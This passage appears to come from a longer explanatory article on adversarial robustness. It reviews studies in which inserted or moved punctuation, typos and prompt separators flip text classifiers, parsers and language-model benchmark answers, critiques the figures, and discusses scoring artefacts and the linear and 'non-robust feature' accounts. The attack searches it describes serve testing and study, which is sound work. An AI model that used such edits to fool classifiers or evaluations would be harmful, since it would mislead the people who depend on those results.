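CoLA produced the highest rates, but it is also the task on which punctuation is most likely to change the right answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that most people "probably consider, even though the courts didn't actually find, Klaus guilty of murder". The classifier correctly accepted it with a score of 99.7 per cent. When a comma was added between "guilty" and "of murder", the classifier rejected the sentence with a score of 96.6 per cent. Many careful readers would also reject "guilty, of murder", since nothing justifies the comma.

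The same doubt applies to the figures for moving a mark. CoLA sentences contain 1.15 marks on average, so in most of them the only mark to move is probably the final full stop. Moving it turns "The dog barked." into something like "The dog. barked", which is no longer an acceptable sentence. Just 12 moves per sentence were enough to flip about 80 per cent of the sentences, but in many cases the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

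These classifiers had learned from normally punctuated sentences, and nothing in the labels trained them to ignore a full stop in the middle of a clause. Wang and colleagues could reply that CoLA's labels reflect judgements about words and their order, so a classifier should ignore punctuation. A tester may adopt that rule, but would then need to train or instruct the classifier to follow it.

The direction of a flip helps show whether the new answer is wrong. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, give examples in both directions from a BERT classifier trained on CoLA. The classifier rejected "terry delighted." but accepted "terry delighted;". The semicolon does not supply the missing object, so the new answer is wrong. The classifier also accepted "i walk and dana runs." but rejected "i walk, dana runs." That rejection is defensible, because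 many style guides treat a comma between two full sentences as an error.

Gao and Oates concede that their altered sentences are unlikely to be linguistically acceptable, which would explain some of the fall in the classifier's score, but they still see the examples as a sign that the classifier is easily confused. Wang and colleagues do not give separate rates for flips from acceptable to unacceptable and flips in the other direction. Separate rates would show how many of the CoLA flips are clear errors.

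The QQP and WANLI results are better evidence, because one stray mark seldom changes whether two questions mean the same thing. But an exhaustive search finds the exceptions. If one insertion in 1,000 changed the meaning of a WANLI pair, a set of 1,161 insertions would contain about one on average, and a good model would change its answer in that case.

Wang and colleagues argue that the edits barely affect human understanding, but they report no human labels for the altered texts. Collecting labels would take little work compared with the search, since labellers need to see only one successful edit per item. If labellers judged the new answer to be right in 30 per cent of the QQP flips, for example, the rate of real errors for the first DistilBERT model would be 33 per cent rather than 47 per cent.

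### The missing triceratops

Wang and colleagues also tested single punctuation marks on Stable Diffusion V2, a text-to-image model. The prompt "a professional photograph of an astronaut riding a triceratops" produced an image containing both, but when they added a full stop after "astronaut", the triceratops was missing. A reader would probably take the full stop for a typing error and still expect a triceratops in the image.

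The full stop lowered the astronaut prompt's score from 0.328 to 0.248 on CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. On a test set of captions for Pokémon pictures, the worst insertion, found by exhaustive search, lowered the average score from 0.328 to 0.261. A single guessed insertion lowered it only to 0.318.

These results are less clear than a changed label. An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different pictures, and the lowest score out of several hundred images will be below average even if the prompt never changes. A fair test would use the same starting noise for every version of the prompt and repeat the comparison with several different starts. For the triceratops, it should count how often the animal disappears with the full stop and without it.

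Single insertions also affected tasks with written or numerical outputs. In summarisation, insertions found by exhaustive search lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 11.69 to 5.22. One guessed insertion lowered it to 10.91. For models that score the similarity of two sentences, the correlation with human scores fell from about 0.80 to 0.70 with exhaustive search and to 0.79 with one guess.

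### The linear explanation and the proof of eventual success

Wang and colleagues explain the power of punctuation with a linear formula, in which each token has a number x and each position has a weight w:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Replacing a word changes one term, but inserting a punctuation mark shifts every later token by one position, which pairs each with a different weight. They calculate that an insertion at position i changes n − i + 2 terms, or nine for an insertion at position 3 of a ten-token text. They conclude that punctuation can disturb a model more than a changed letter or word can.

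An edit that changes more terms does not always change the total more. Suppose the tokens have the values 1, 3 and 5, every weight is 2, and there is no constant, so the total is 18. Inserting a punctuation mark with the value 0 after the first token moves the 3 and the 5 one position later, but the total is still 18. Replacing the original 3 with a 9 changes only one term and raises the total to 30.

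The formula also fits the tested models poorly. They are transformers, which use both the tokens and their positions to calculate how strongly tokens affect one another, so a token's position alone doesn't determine its weight. Changing a letter can also shift the positions of later tokens, because a misspelled word may split into more tokens.

The explanation does not cover all the flips that Wang and colleagues found. Replacing one punctuation mark with another changes nothing in their formula, but it flipped 74.6 per cent of the CoLA sentences with ELECTRA and 54.8 per cent of the WANLI pairs with DeBERTa. Which mark is used must therefore matter a good deal, at least for those models.

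They also offer a proof that inserting many marks must eventually fool any text model. If a model reads at most N tokens and there are k kinds of mark, they count kᴺ candidate texts. Each candidate has some probability of failing to flip the answer, and p is the highest of these probabilities. They multiply the probabilities together and conclude that the chance of at least one flip is at least

1 − p^(kᴺ),

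which approaches 1 as k grows. With p = 0.999 and 10,000 candidates, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.99 per cent.

Most of this conclusion is already contained in the assumptions behind it. Multiplying the probabilities treats the candidates as independent, but a trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same text, and similar texts tend to get similar answers. If a comma after the third word fails to flip the decision, a semicolon in the same place is more likely to fail too.

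The proof also assumes that p is below 1 and does not approach 1 as more marks become available. A classifier that deletes all punctuation before processing the text breaks this assumption, because inserting any number of marks leaves its answer unchanged, so every candidate is certain to fail.

The number of insertions also matters. The model processes only the first N tokens, so inserting N marks at the start of the text would push all the original words past that limit. That edit would not be small, and a changed answer would be unsurprising. The proof therefore adds little to the measured flip rates, which are evidence only about the six tested models.

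### Apostrophes and hyphens inside words

Other researchers put the marks inside words, where they break up the familiar spelling. *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The search ranks words by how much the score changes when each one is deleted. It then inserts a mark into the top-ranked word, keeps the best version, and moves to the next word until the classifier's answer flips or no words are left.

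Adding apostrophes and hyphens to film reviews reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 83.8 to 17.4 per cent. The search used an average of 75 queries per review and altered about 18 per cent of the words, far more than Wang and colleagues' single mark. However, the classifier changed its label for one review from negative to positive after "without" became "withou't".

Accuracy fell to 19.6 per cent when the search could use only apostrophes and to 33.4 per cent when it could use only hyphens. In a separate comparison on the same reviews, inserting full stops left accuracy 4.6 to 8.2 percentage points lower than inserting letters did, depending on the letter.

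Formento and colleagues then tested whether people could still read the altered words. They had two people take an adapted version of a standard reading test, reading a list of words aloud against the clock. The program altered most of the words and put a symbol into most of the gaps between letters, so the text was far more heavily marked than "withou't". With full stops, for example, "financially" became "f.i.n.a.n.c.i.a.l.l.y".

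| Symbols inserted | Words per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 0% |
| Apostrophes only | 63.4 | 1.4% |
| Mixed punctuation | 32.5 | 6.2% |
| Letters | 7.0 | 71.4% |

Apostrophes slowed the two readers by about 27 per cent, while inserted letters made the words almost unreadable. Two readers are too small a sample to measure the slowdown precisely, but the difference between the two effects is very large. In another check, reviewers correctly labelled 98 per cent of the texts altered with apostrophes and hyphens.

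The edited texts are still legible, but the stray marks are easy to spot, and Formento and colleagues themselves call them very noticeable. Yet the texts scored a perfect 1 on an automatic similarity measure, the same as two identical texts would. A score close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that an attack is "imperceptible" to people.

### Parsers and missing punctuation

In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) removed all the full stops and commas from newspaper sentences, or added more at random, instead of searching for the most damaging mark as the methods above do. They tested five dependency parsers, programs that link each word to the word it depends on, such as "dog" to "barked" in "The dog barked". Three used neural networks and two used older methods.

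The scores below give the share of words, not counting punctuation marks, that a parser linked correctly and with the right type of link. For the last column, the program added a comma at each position with a probability of 10 per cent, and a full stop with the same probability.

| Parser | As written | Punctuation removed | Marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUParser (neural) | 91.8% | 86.9% | 79.4% |
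| KGraphs (neural) | 91.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Stanford (neural) | 87.0% | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| TurboParser (older) | 89.4% | 85.2% | 80.2% |
| MaltParser (older) | 85.8% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| UUParser trained without full stops and commas | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Removing punctuation increased UUParser's errors from 8.2 to 13.1 per cent of words, a rise of about 60 per cent. In the text of their paper, Søgaard and colleagues give the rise as 67 per cent, which does not match their table. A version of the parser that ignored full stops and commas was unaffected by the changes, but it scored two percentage points lower than the original on sentences with normal punctuation.

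When punctuation was removed, errors rose by 42 to 60 per cent for neural parsers and by 37 to 40 per cent for older ones. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive to punctuation, but the same number of added errors produces a larger relative increase for a parser that made few errors to begin with. In percentage points, the older MaltParser lost slightly more accuracy (5.3) than the neural UUParser (4.9).

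The neural Stanford parser and the older MaltParser lost the most when punctuation marks were added, about 18 points each. Neither can produce links that cross, and an extra full stop or comma can make crossing links necessary. A parser's design seems to matter at least as much here as whether it uses a neural network.

The removal test also assumes that removing a comma doesn't change a sentence's correct structure. People can usually recover that structure without the comma, but they sometimes fail too, as with the deer sentence discussed earlier. Some of the lost accuracy may come from sentences that are hard for anyone to read without their commas.

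### Do the figures apply to current models?

Most of these experiments used BERT and related models from about 2018 to 2021, or older parsers. Such a model is usually trained on one task and returns a label from a fixed set. Current language models are much larger, are further trained to follow instructions, and answer in text. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Wang and colleagues' exhaustive test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the rates of 47 to 94 per cent cannot be assumed to apply to them.

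Instruction training probably helps with some edits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, on text split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. Models with only general pretraining failed to write coherent answers. Models could handle the split text after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. A typo also splits a word into unusual tokens, so tuned models may handle typos better than the old classifiers did. However, *Broken Tokens?* scored spelling, grammar and general response quality, which can all stay high even when an edit changes the model's decision.

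Small edits can still change the answers of newer models. *perturber* (2026), a program that makes such edits to test questions, comes with twelve documented cases in which an edit changed a language model's answer to a wrong one. The program can remove apostrophes, put spaces around punctuation, introduce typos or insert invisible characters. The twelve cases are selected examples, three for each of four kinds of edit, so they do not show how often these edits lead to wrong answers.

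Some of these edits also combine changes that a tester may want to separate. The setting that drops final punctuation in *perturber* also lowercases the first letter of each sentence, so a flip could come from either change. Removing an apostrophe can turn "it's" into "its", which is a different word.

*Brittlebench* found that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by several percentage points on average, even for the largest models it tested. These drops are small compared with Wang and colleagues' flip rates, but they are averaged over edits chosen without searching for ones that change the answer. Accuracy can also stay level while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

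*Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) modified Llama models to compress each sentence into a few special tokens, which saves memory on long texts. One benchmark listed questions with their labels but put no full stop after each label, so the modified model compressed the label together with the next question. Adding a full stop nearly doubled the model's score on that benchmark. Ordinary models do not compress text this way, so the size of the effect does not carry over to them.

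The older figures are still relevant to anyone using a small BERT-type classifier, and the exhaustive test is quick enough to repeat on the actual system. Testing 1,000 items as long as the WANLI pairs takes about 1.16 million queries, which would take about 20 minutes on a local classifier that answers 1,000 queries a second and about 32 hours on a large language model that answers ten. With the large language model, a tester may therefore have to use fewer items or a sample of the possible marks.

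## Measuring how punctuation and formatting move a language model's answers

A language model usually gets a question as part of a longer prompt, with instructions, labels such as "Answer:" and sometimes a few solved examples. The prompt's writer chooses the punctuation and spacing between these parts. In a test, the same choice applies to every question, so changing one separator can change hundreds of answers.

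### The procedure

A tester can measure the effect in five steps:

1. Fix the items, the model version and its settings before seeing any results.
2. List the variants, which are prompts that ask for the same thing in a different format. If there are too many to run, draw a random sample.
3. Run the unchanged prompt as many times as there are variants. Differences between these runs are sampling noise, which arises because many systems pick each token partly at random.
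4. Run every variant on every item, and save the full replies as well as the scores.
5. Report the mean score, the worst score, the spread and the flip rate, next to the same four figures for the unchanged prompt.

Step 3 matters because noise alone can produce a high flip rate. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to an item 95 per cent of the time. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one unusual answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If every item behaved this way, a test with ten variants would show a flip rate of about 40 per cent even if the format had no effect. Making the model always pick the most probable token removes most of the noise, but answers from a model on a company's servers may still vary a little between runs.

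The spread also tends to grow with the number of variants tested, because each additional variant is another chance of an extreme score. A spread over 100 formats is therefore not comparable with a spread over ten.

### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a tester runs 200 items with ten variants, one of which is the original prompt, and gets these results:

| Items | Answers over the ten variants | Right answers per variant |
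|---|---|---|
| 133 | Right every time | 133 |
| 37 | The same wrong answer every time | 0 |
| 30 | Right under nine variants, wrong under one | 27 |

Each variant gets a different three of the last 30 items wrong, so each gets 160 of the 200 items right and scores 80 per cent. The mean and worst scores are both 80 per cent, and the spread is zero. But 30 items flip, a rate of 15 per cent, and only 133 (66.5 per cent) are right under every variant.

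If the answers to eight items changed across ten runs of the unchanged prompt, noise would account for about 4 of the 15 percentage points. The format would account for the rest, an effect that does not show up in the scores. This effect would matter to someone who relies on a single answer, though someone comparing models by their average score could ignore it.

### Thirty separators

In the best-known study, from 2023, Melanie Sclar, Yejin Choi and colleagues varied details such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found that scores on a set of language tasks differed by up to 76 points, as Su, Zhang and colleagues recount in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025). That was the largest difference in the 2023 study, which used models of the time, so it doesn't show how much scores typically vary or how much they vary for current models.

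Many tests put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. Su and colleagues (not the team behind the one-pixel attack) varied only the single character between examples. They tried 30 separators: the line break and 29 marks such as the comma, "#" and "?". The table gives the results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the spreads on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA).

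| Model | Best MMLU score | Worst MMLU score | MMLU spread | ARC spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 40.1% ($) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59% (@) | 32.97% (?) | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

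Su and colleagues report that Qwen's MMLU score varies by 23.5 points depending on the separator. They name "#" as the worst separator in their summary, but "$" scores lower in their full results, which makes the spread 25.0 points.

Some of the large spreads depend on one separator. Gemma scored between 79.0 and 81.4 per cent on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the 30 separators, and 65.0 per cent with the question mark. Without the question mark, its spread would be 2.4 points instead of 16.4. A tester could also dispute whether the question mark is neutral, because it comes straight after an example's answer and turns "Answer: B" into "Answer: B?", which makes the answer look uncertain. A person would still understand the task, but a report of the spread should list the separators used.

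Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle, but their results for the two Llama models are mixed. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) reduced the spread by about two points on MMLU and three on ARC, and increased it by 11 on CommonsenseQA.

They also say that a suitable separator can put any model in first place. For the three smaller models on MMLU, the full results support this only if each model can have a different separator. For example, Llama comes first if it gets line breaks while Qwen gets "$" and Gemma gets "?". When all three have the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five, so Llama never comes first. A reader comparing published scores should therefore check that every model was tested with the same format, though even then the order of the top two can depend on the format.

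Increasing the number of examples from two to ten did not remove the effect. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the team replaced the meaningful labels with codes such as "class_00", so the model had to learn the categories from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

The smaller models score low on MMLU, where guessing among four options gets 25 per cent right. Su and colleagues say they aimed for a consistent procedure rather than the best possible scores. Their published settings also leave no space between the "Answer:" label and the answer, so the examples contain "Answer:B". This unusual format may have made the models depend more on the separator than they would with an ordinary prompt.

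### Attention, and naming the separator

To study the cause, Su and colleagues used a lookup task in which the prompt lists keys and their values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on the separator.

The team then compared line breaks with spaces by measuring the right key's score against the average score for the other keys. With line breaks, the right key's score was 25 per cent higher, a difference too large to be chance. They conclude that a good separator directs the model's attention, which determines how strongly one token affects another, to the relevant part of the prompt.

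However, the scores come from feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. The result therefore shows that the right key had more influence on the answer, as expected when the model answers correctly more often, but it does not establish that a shift in attention caused the improvement. A later section covers studies from 2026 that look for the cause in more detail.

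Su and colleagues also tried naming the separator in an extra line of the prompt. This raised Qwen's average MMLU score over the 30 separators by 14.2 points, from 49.7 to 63.9 per cent. Both Llama models gained about 3 points. All three models' averages also rose on the other two benchmarks. The paper's summary table puts the 14.2 in the wrong column and swaps the rows with and without the extra line.

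In the full results, the extra line sometimes made the spread larger, and a higher average does not imply a smaller spread.

| Model and benchmark | Spread without the extra line | Spread with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 40.0 | 17.9 |

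Llama-3.1-8B scored much higher on CommonsenseQA with most separators when the prompt named the separator, but it still scored only 28.0 per cent with the underscore. Naming the separator takes little effort and is worth trying, but the tester has to measure the spread in scores again afterwards.

The team also advises using a line break or an exclamation mark, which both did well across the open models. This advice does not hold for GPT-4o, which had its third-lowest score, 61.0 per cent, with the exclamation mark and also scored below its average with the line break.

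Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on data with randomly chosen separators and found no consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. There was little left to improve, because after ordinary fine-tuning the model's MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0 to 58.1 per cent over the 30 separators. Even a small model, then, need not have a spread of 20 points. The team gives no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training removed the sensitivity or the model never had much.

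### Newer models and heavier edits

*Brittlebench* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and edits the question instead of the separators between examples. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Typos | Runs of extra spaces | Spaces around punctuation | Quotation marks at both ends | Line breaks at both ends |
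|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −5.5 | +0.1 | −6.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −9.4 | −1.1 | −21.6 | −3.3 |

The edits that hurt the two commercial models most were not small. The typo setting gives each word a 50 per cent chance of an error. The extra-space setting gives each character a 10 per cent chance of being followed by one to ten added spaces, so a 200-character question would gain about 20 runs of spaces. Padding puts five copies of a character at each end of the prompt. The lightest edit, adding spaces around punctuation, barely affected four of the five models in the table but lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points.

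Claude Opus 4.5 also handled padding well, while some open models did much worse with it. Quotation marks at both ends halved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 16.5 points, or by 27.3 points when the prompt included solved examples.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at higher reasoning settings. The results also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. When *Brittlebench* resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 per cent interval for the largest drop under edits to words and spacing was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. Both models have newer versions, to which these figures may not apply.

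Applying a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases. Pairs of edits usually lowered accuracy more than single edits did, and they cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45 points.

Edits to words and spacing in the prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent. The models often copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the code failed to run even when its logic was sound. These failures do not show that the models misunderstood the exercises.

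### A score for brittleness

*Brittlebench* also calculates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the format and how much comes from some questions being harder than others. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the variants, the variance for that question is p(1 − p). This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and highest when p is one half. The brittleness score is the average of these variances divided by the total variance, a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy.

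In the 200-item example, 30 items have p = 0.9 and the others have p = 0 or 1. The average of p(1 − p) is 30 × 0.09 / 200 = 0.0135, and the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the brittleness score is about 8 per cent. If the 30 items had been right under only half the variants, with 145 items always right to keep the accuracy at 80 per cent, the score would be 23 per cent. The flip rate is 15 per cent in both cases because it counts only how many items change, while the brittleness score also reflects how often they change.

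The score was about 50 per cent for most of the open models and above 25 per cent for the commercial models. *Brittlebench* treats these figures as upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so some of the variation could be sampling noise. The score also depends on the edits used, and heavier edits would raise it. It can therefore be used to compare models tested with the same edits, but not as a fixed property of a model.

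### A medical test

The medical evidence in this area is weaker. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. One set of edits replaced terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and another rearranged or reworded sentences, but neither changed punctuation alone.

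GPT-3.5's response rate, the share of valid replies, fell from 99.2 per cent to 96.1 per cent with synonyms and 94.2 per cent with rewording. BioBERT's fell from 98.1 per cent to 95.7 and 93.4 per cent. In the conclusion, Alkaeed calls falls of about this size losses of accuracy, but a valid reply can still name the wrong disease. The other measures compare the wording of replies, and Alkaeed acknowledges that they can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

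In one example, a model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description but pulmonary oedema after the sentences were rearranged. However, some of the edits may have changed the question. For example, the paper treats "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the body. The study shows that rewording can change these models' replies, but it does not give a reliable rate of changed diagnoses.

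### Wrong answers and unread answers

A score can also fall because the scoring program misreads the reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such misreadings explain much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt that differed in wording and in details such as whether letters or numbers labelled the options.

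In one common scoring method, a program searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed form. If the correct answer is listed as "B" and the model writes "the second option", the program may mark it wrong. Another method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the highest, without having the model write a reply.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can give a different answer from the one the model would write. Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is C", so almost all the probability for the first token goes to "The". The program compares only the letters, with perhaps 0.002 for "A" and 0.001 for "C", and records "A". A new separator could reverse the order of these tiny values without changing the sentence the model would write.

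Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a language model acting as judge, which read each full reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring put Gemma-2-9B's accuracy anywhere from 25 to 90 per cent across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (They give the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a deviation cannot differ by more than about 2.5, so they probably meant 1.7.)

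The rankings also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between prompts for four open models on ARC-Challenge rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. A second judge model gave almost the same results. On the MATH problem set, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge, so a careful scoring program can also avoid the instability.

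Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. Correctness changed at least once for 27 per cent of the questions overall, and for 48 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present the 73 per cent whose correctness never changed as evidence of stability, but the true flip rates may be higher, because these figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

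Gemma's results on ARC-Challenge resemble the 200-item example. Its accuracy hardly moved between prompts, yet its answers to 14 per cent of the questions changed between right and wrong. The case for a scoring artefact is therefore strong for average scores and rankings but weaker for individual answers. These tests also reworded the prompts rather than varying single separators, so they do not directly refute Su and colleagues.

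A tester can separate wrong answers from unreadable ones by recording each reply as right, wrong or unreadable. Suppose one format gives 160 right and 40 wrong answers on 200 items, while another gives 120 right, 30 wrong and 50 unreadable. If unreadable replies count as wrong, the score falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Among readable replies, the score is 80 per cent for both formats.

Leaving out replies the scoring program cannot read can also mislead, since they may come mostly from hard questions. A person can check the scoring more safely by reading a sample of replies from the best and worst formats and recording which option each one chooses, without knowing the format or the correct answer. The scoring is at fault if the reader finds a clear answer that the program missed, but the model changed its decision if the reader finds different answers to the same question in the two formats.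 The tester should report replies with no clear answer separately, because they are still failures for any software that needs one.

In the main results of *Brittlebench*, typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. A separate analysis excluded questions with replies that the scoring program could not read, and found a drop of 2.8 points, or 2.4 when the model reasoned step by step before answering. Unreadable replies may explain part of the difference between 5.1 and 2.8, but the separate analysis also weighted the benchmarks differently. The drops of 2.8 and 2.4 points are real losses of accuracy, since unreadable replies cannot account for them.

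### The GPT-4o figure

The largest spread in the separator study, GPT-4o's fall from 78.59 to 32.97 per cent, was measured with a program that searched each reply for the answer. Su and colleagues could not use log-likelihood scoring because OpenAI's service did not provide the probabilities it requires. The standard search pattern did not extract answers from the replies properly, so they wrote their own pattern.

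Their pattern matches a letter from A to D at the start of the reply or after a word such as "answer". The letter and any closing bracket must be followed by a full stop, a space or the end of the text, so the pattern would miss "B?" and "B:". GPT-4o's two lowest scores were for the question mark (32.97 per cent) and the colon (48.89 per cent). With the other 28 separators, it scored between 61.0 and 78.6 per cent.

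GPT-4o may have copied the separator from the examples and put it after its own answer, which would have stopped the program from reading the answer. If GPT-4o still answered 78.59 per cent of the questions correctly but the program missed 58 per cent of its replies at random, its score would be about 33 per cent. GPT-4o cannot have copied every separator, because the program's pattern would also miss "B@", yet "@" gave the highest score. Su and colleagues do not report how many replies the program failed to read, and without that number the 45.6-point spread is not good evidence that GPT-4o changed its answers.

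Su and colleagues scored the open models from probabilities, so the search pattern cannot explain those models' spreads. But Hua and colleagues found that scoring from probabilities can greatly exaggerate sensitivity, including for Gemma-2-9B, which both teams tested. Settling the question would require running the 30 separators again, letting the models write full replies, and having people check a sample of them.

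## Explaining why a small change is enough

Scoring errors account for some reported flips, but in many others the model itself changes its answer. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, most of them for images. These lead to different predictions about which changes will work and which systems will be vulnerable.

### Many faint changes that add up

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google proposed the simplest explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear classifier with n inputs and weights w₁ to wₙ. If each input i changes by dᵢ, the score changes by

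w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

Suppose no input may change by more than e. Each term lowers the score most when dᵢ has size e and the opposite sign to wᵢ, which contributes −e|wᵢ|. Doing this for every input lowers the score by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

In the three-feature classifier from the first section, the absolute weights add up to 3.5, so changing every feature by 0.06 moved the score by 0.21. This exceeded the margin of 0.2 and flipped the decision.

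If each of n inputs changes by e and the weights have an average size of m, the score can shift by e × m × n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same. With an average weight size of 0.05, moving every pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image by one grey level can shift the score by 0.15. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so the same change to each input can shift the score by about 30 if the average weight size is also the same.

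Random noise has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical effect of random shifts grows only with the square root of n. On the 784-pixel image, a change with well-chosen signs therefore has about 28 times the effect of a random one. This fits the early digit experiment, in which noise sixteen times as strong as the chosen changes still left half the answers right.

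Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly because designers choose units that are easy to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and shifts every input value by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. If networks were strongly nonlinear, a single step like this should often fail. With a shift of a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of digits altered in this way, though people could still read them.

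The linear account also predicts that a change made to fool one model will often fool another, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When the deep network and a shallow, nearly linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a network whose units respond only near particular points.

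*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption that a network is linear near a given image. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the linear account implies that an image and its altered version share a region. But the path between them crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes strict linearity near the image. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that small effects add up, because a score can still fall fairly steadily along a path that crosses many regions.

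### Why the sum does not explain one-pixel flips

When only one input may change, no other inputs add to its effect. Changing input i by d moves a linear score by d × |wᵢ|, whatever the size of the image. In the 784-pixel example, turning an average pixel from black to white moves the score by 0.05, a third of the effect of shifting every pixel by one grey level. To match that shift, the single pixel would need a weight three times the average, and a single input in the large colour image would need about 590 times the average.

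Changing a single input can flip a decision based on a linear score if the margin is small or the weights are very uneven. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin work out which change moves a linear score most under different limits. If the limit applies to the total size of the changes, the most effective change alters only the input with the largest gradient, which they compare to a one-pixel attack.

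The linear account can identify which pixel to try first, but it doesn't explain why a single pixel has so much influence. A one-pixel change may also span the whole range from black to white, and the gradient is an unreliable guide to the effect of a change that large.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights that make a model so sensitive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain faint patterns that really do help to predict the label, and that training rewards a model for using them.

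"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after each image undergoes the most harmful change allowed. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images but can favor the wrong label on altered ones.

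An example with two independent measurements shows how such a feature gets a large weight. In class +1, the first measurement has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In class −1, the averages have the opposite sign. Both measurements separate the classes equally well, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier weights each measurement by its class +1 average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10.

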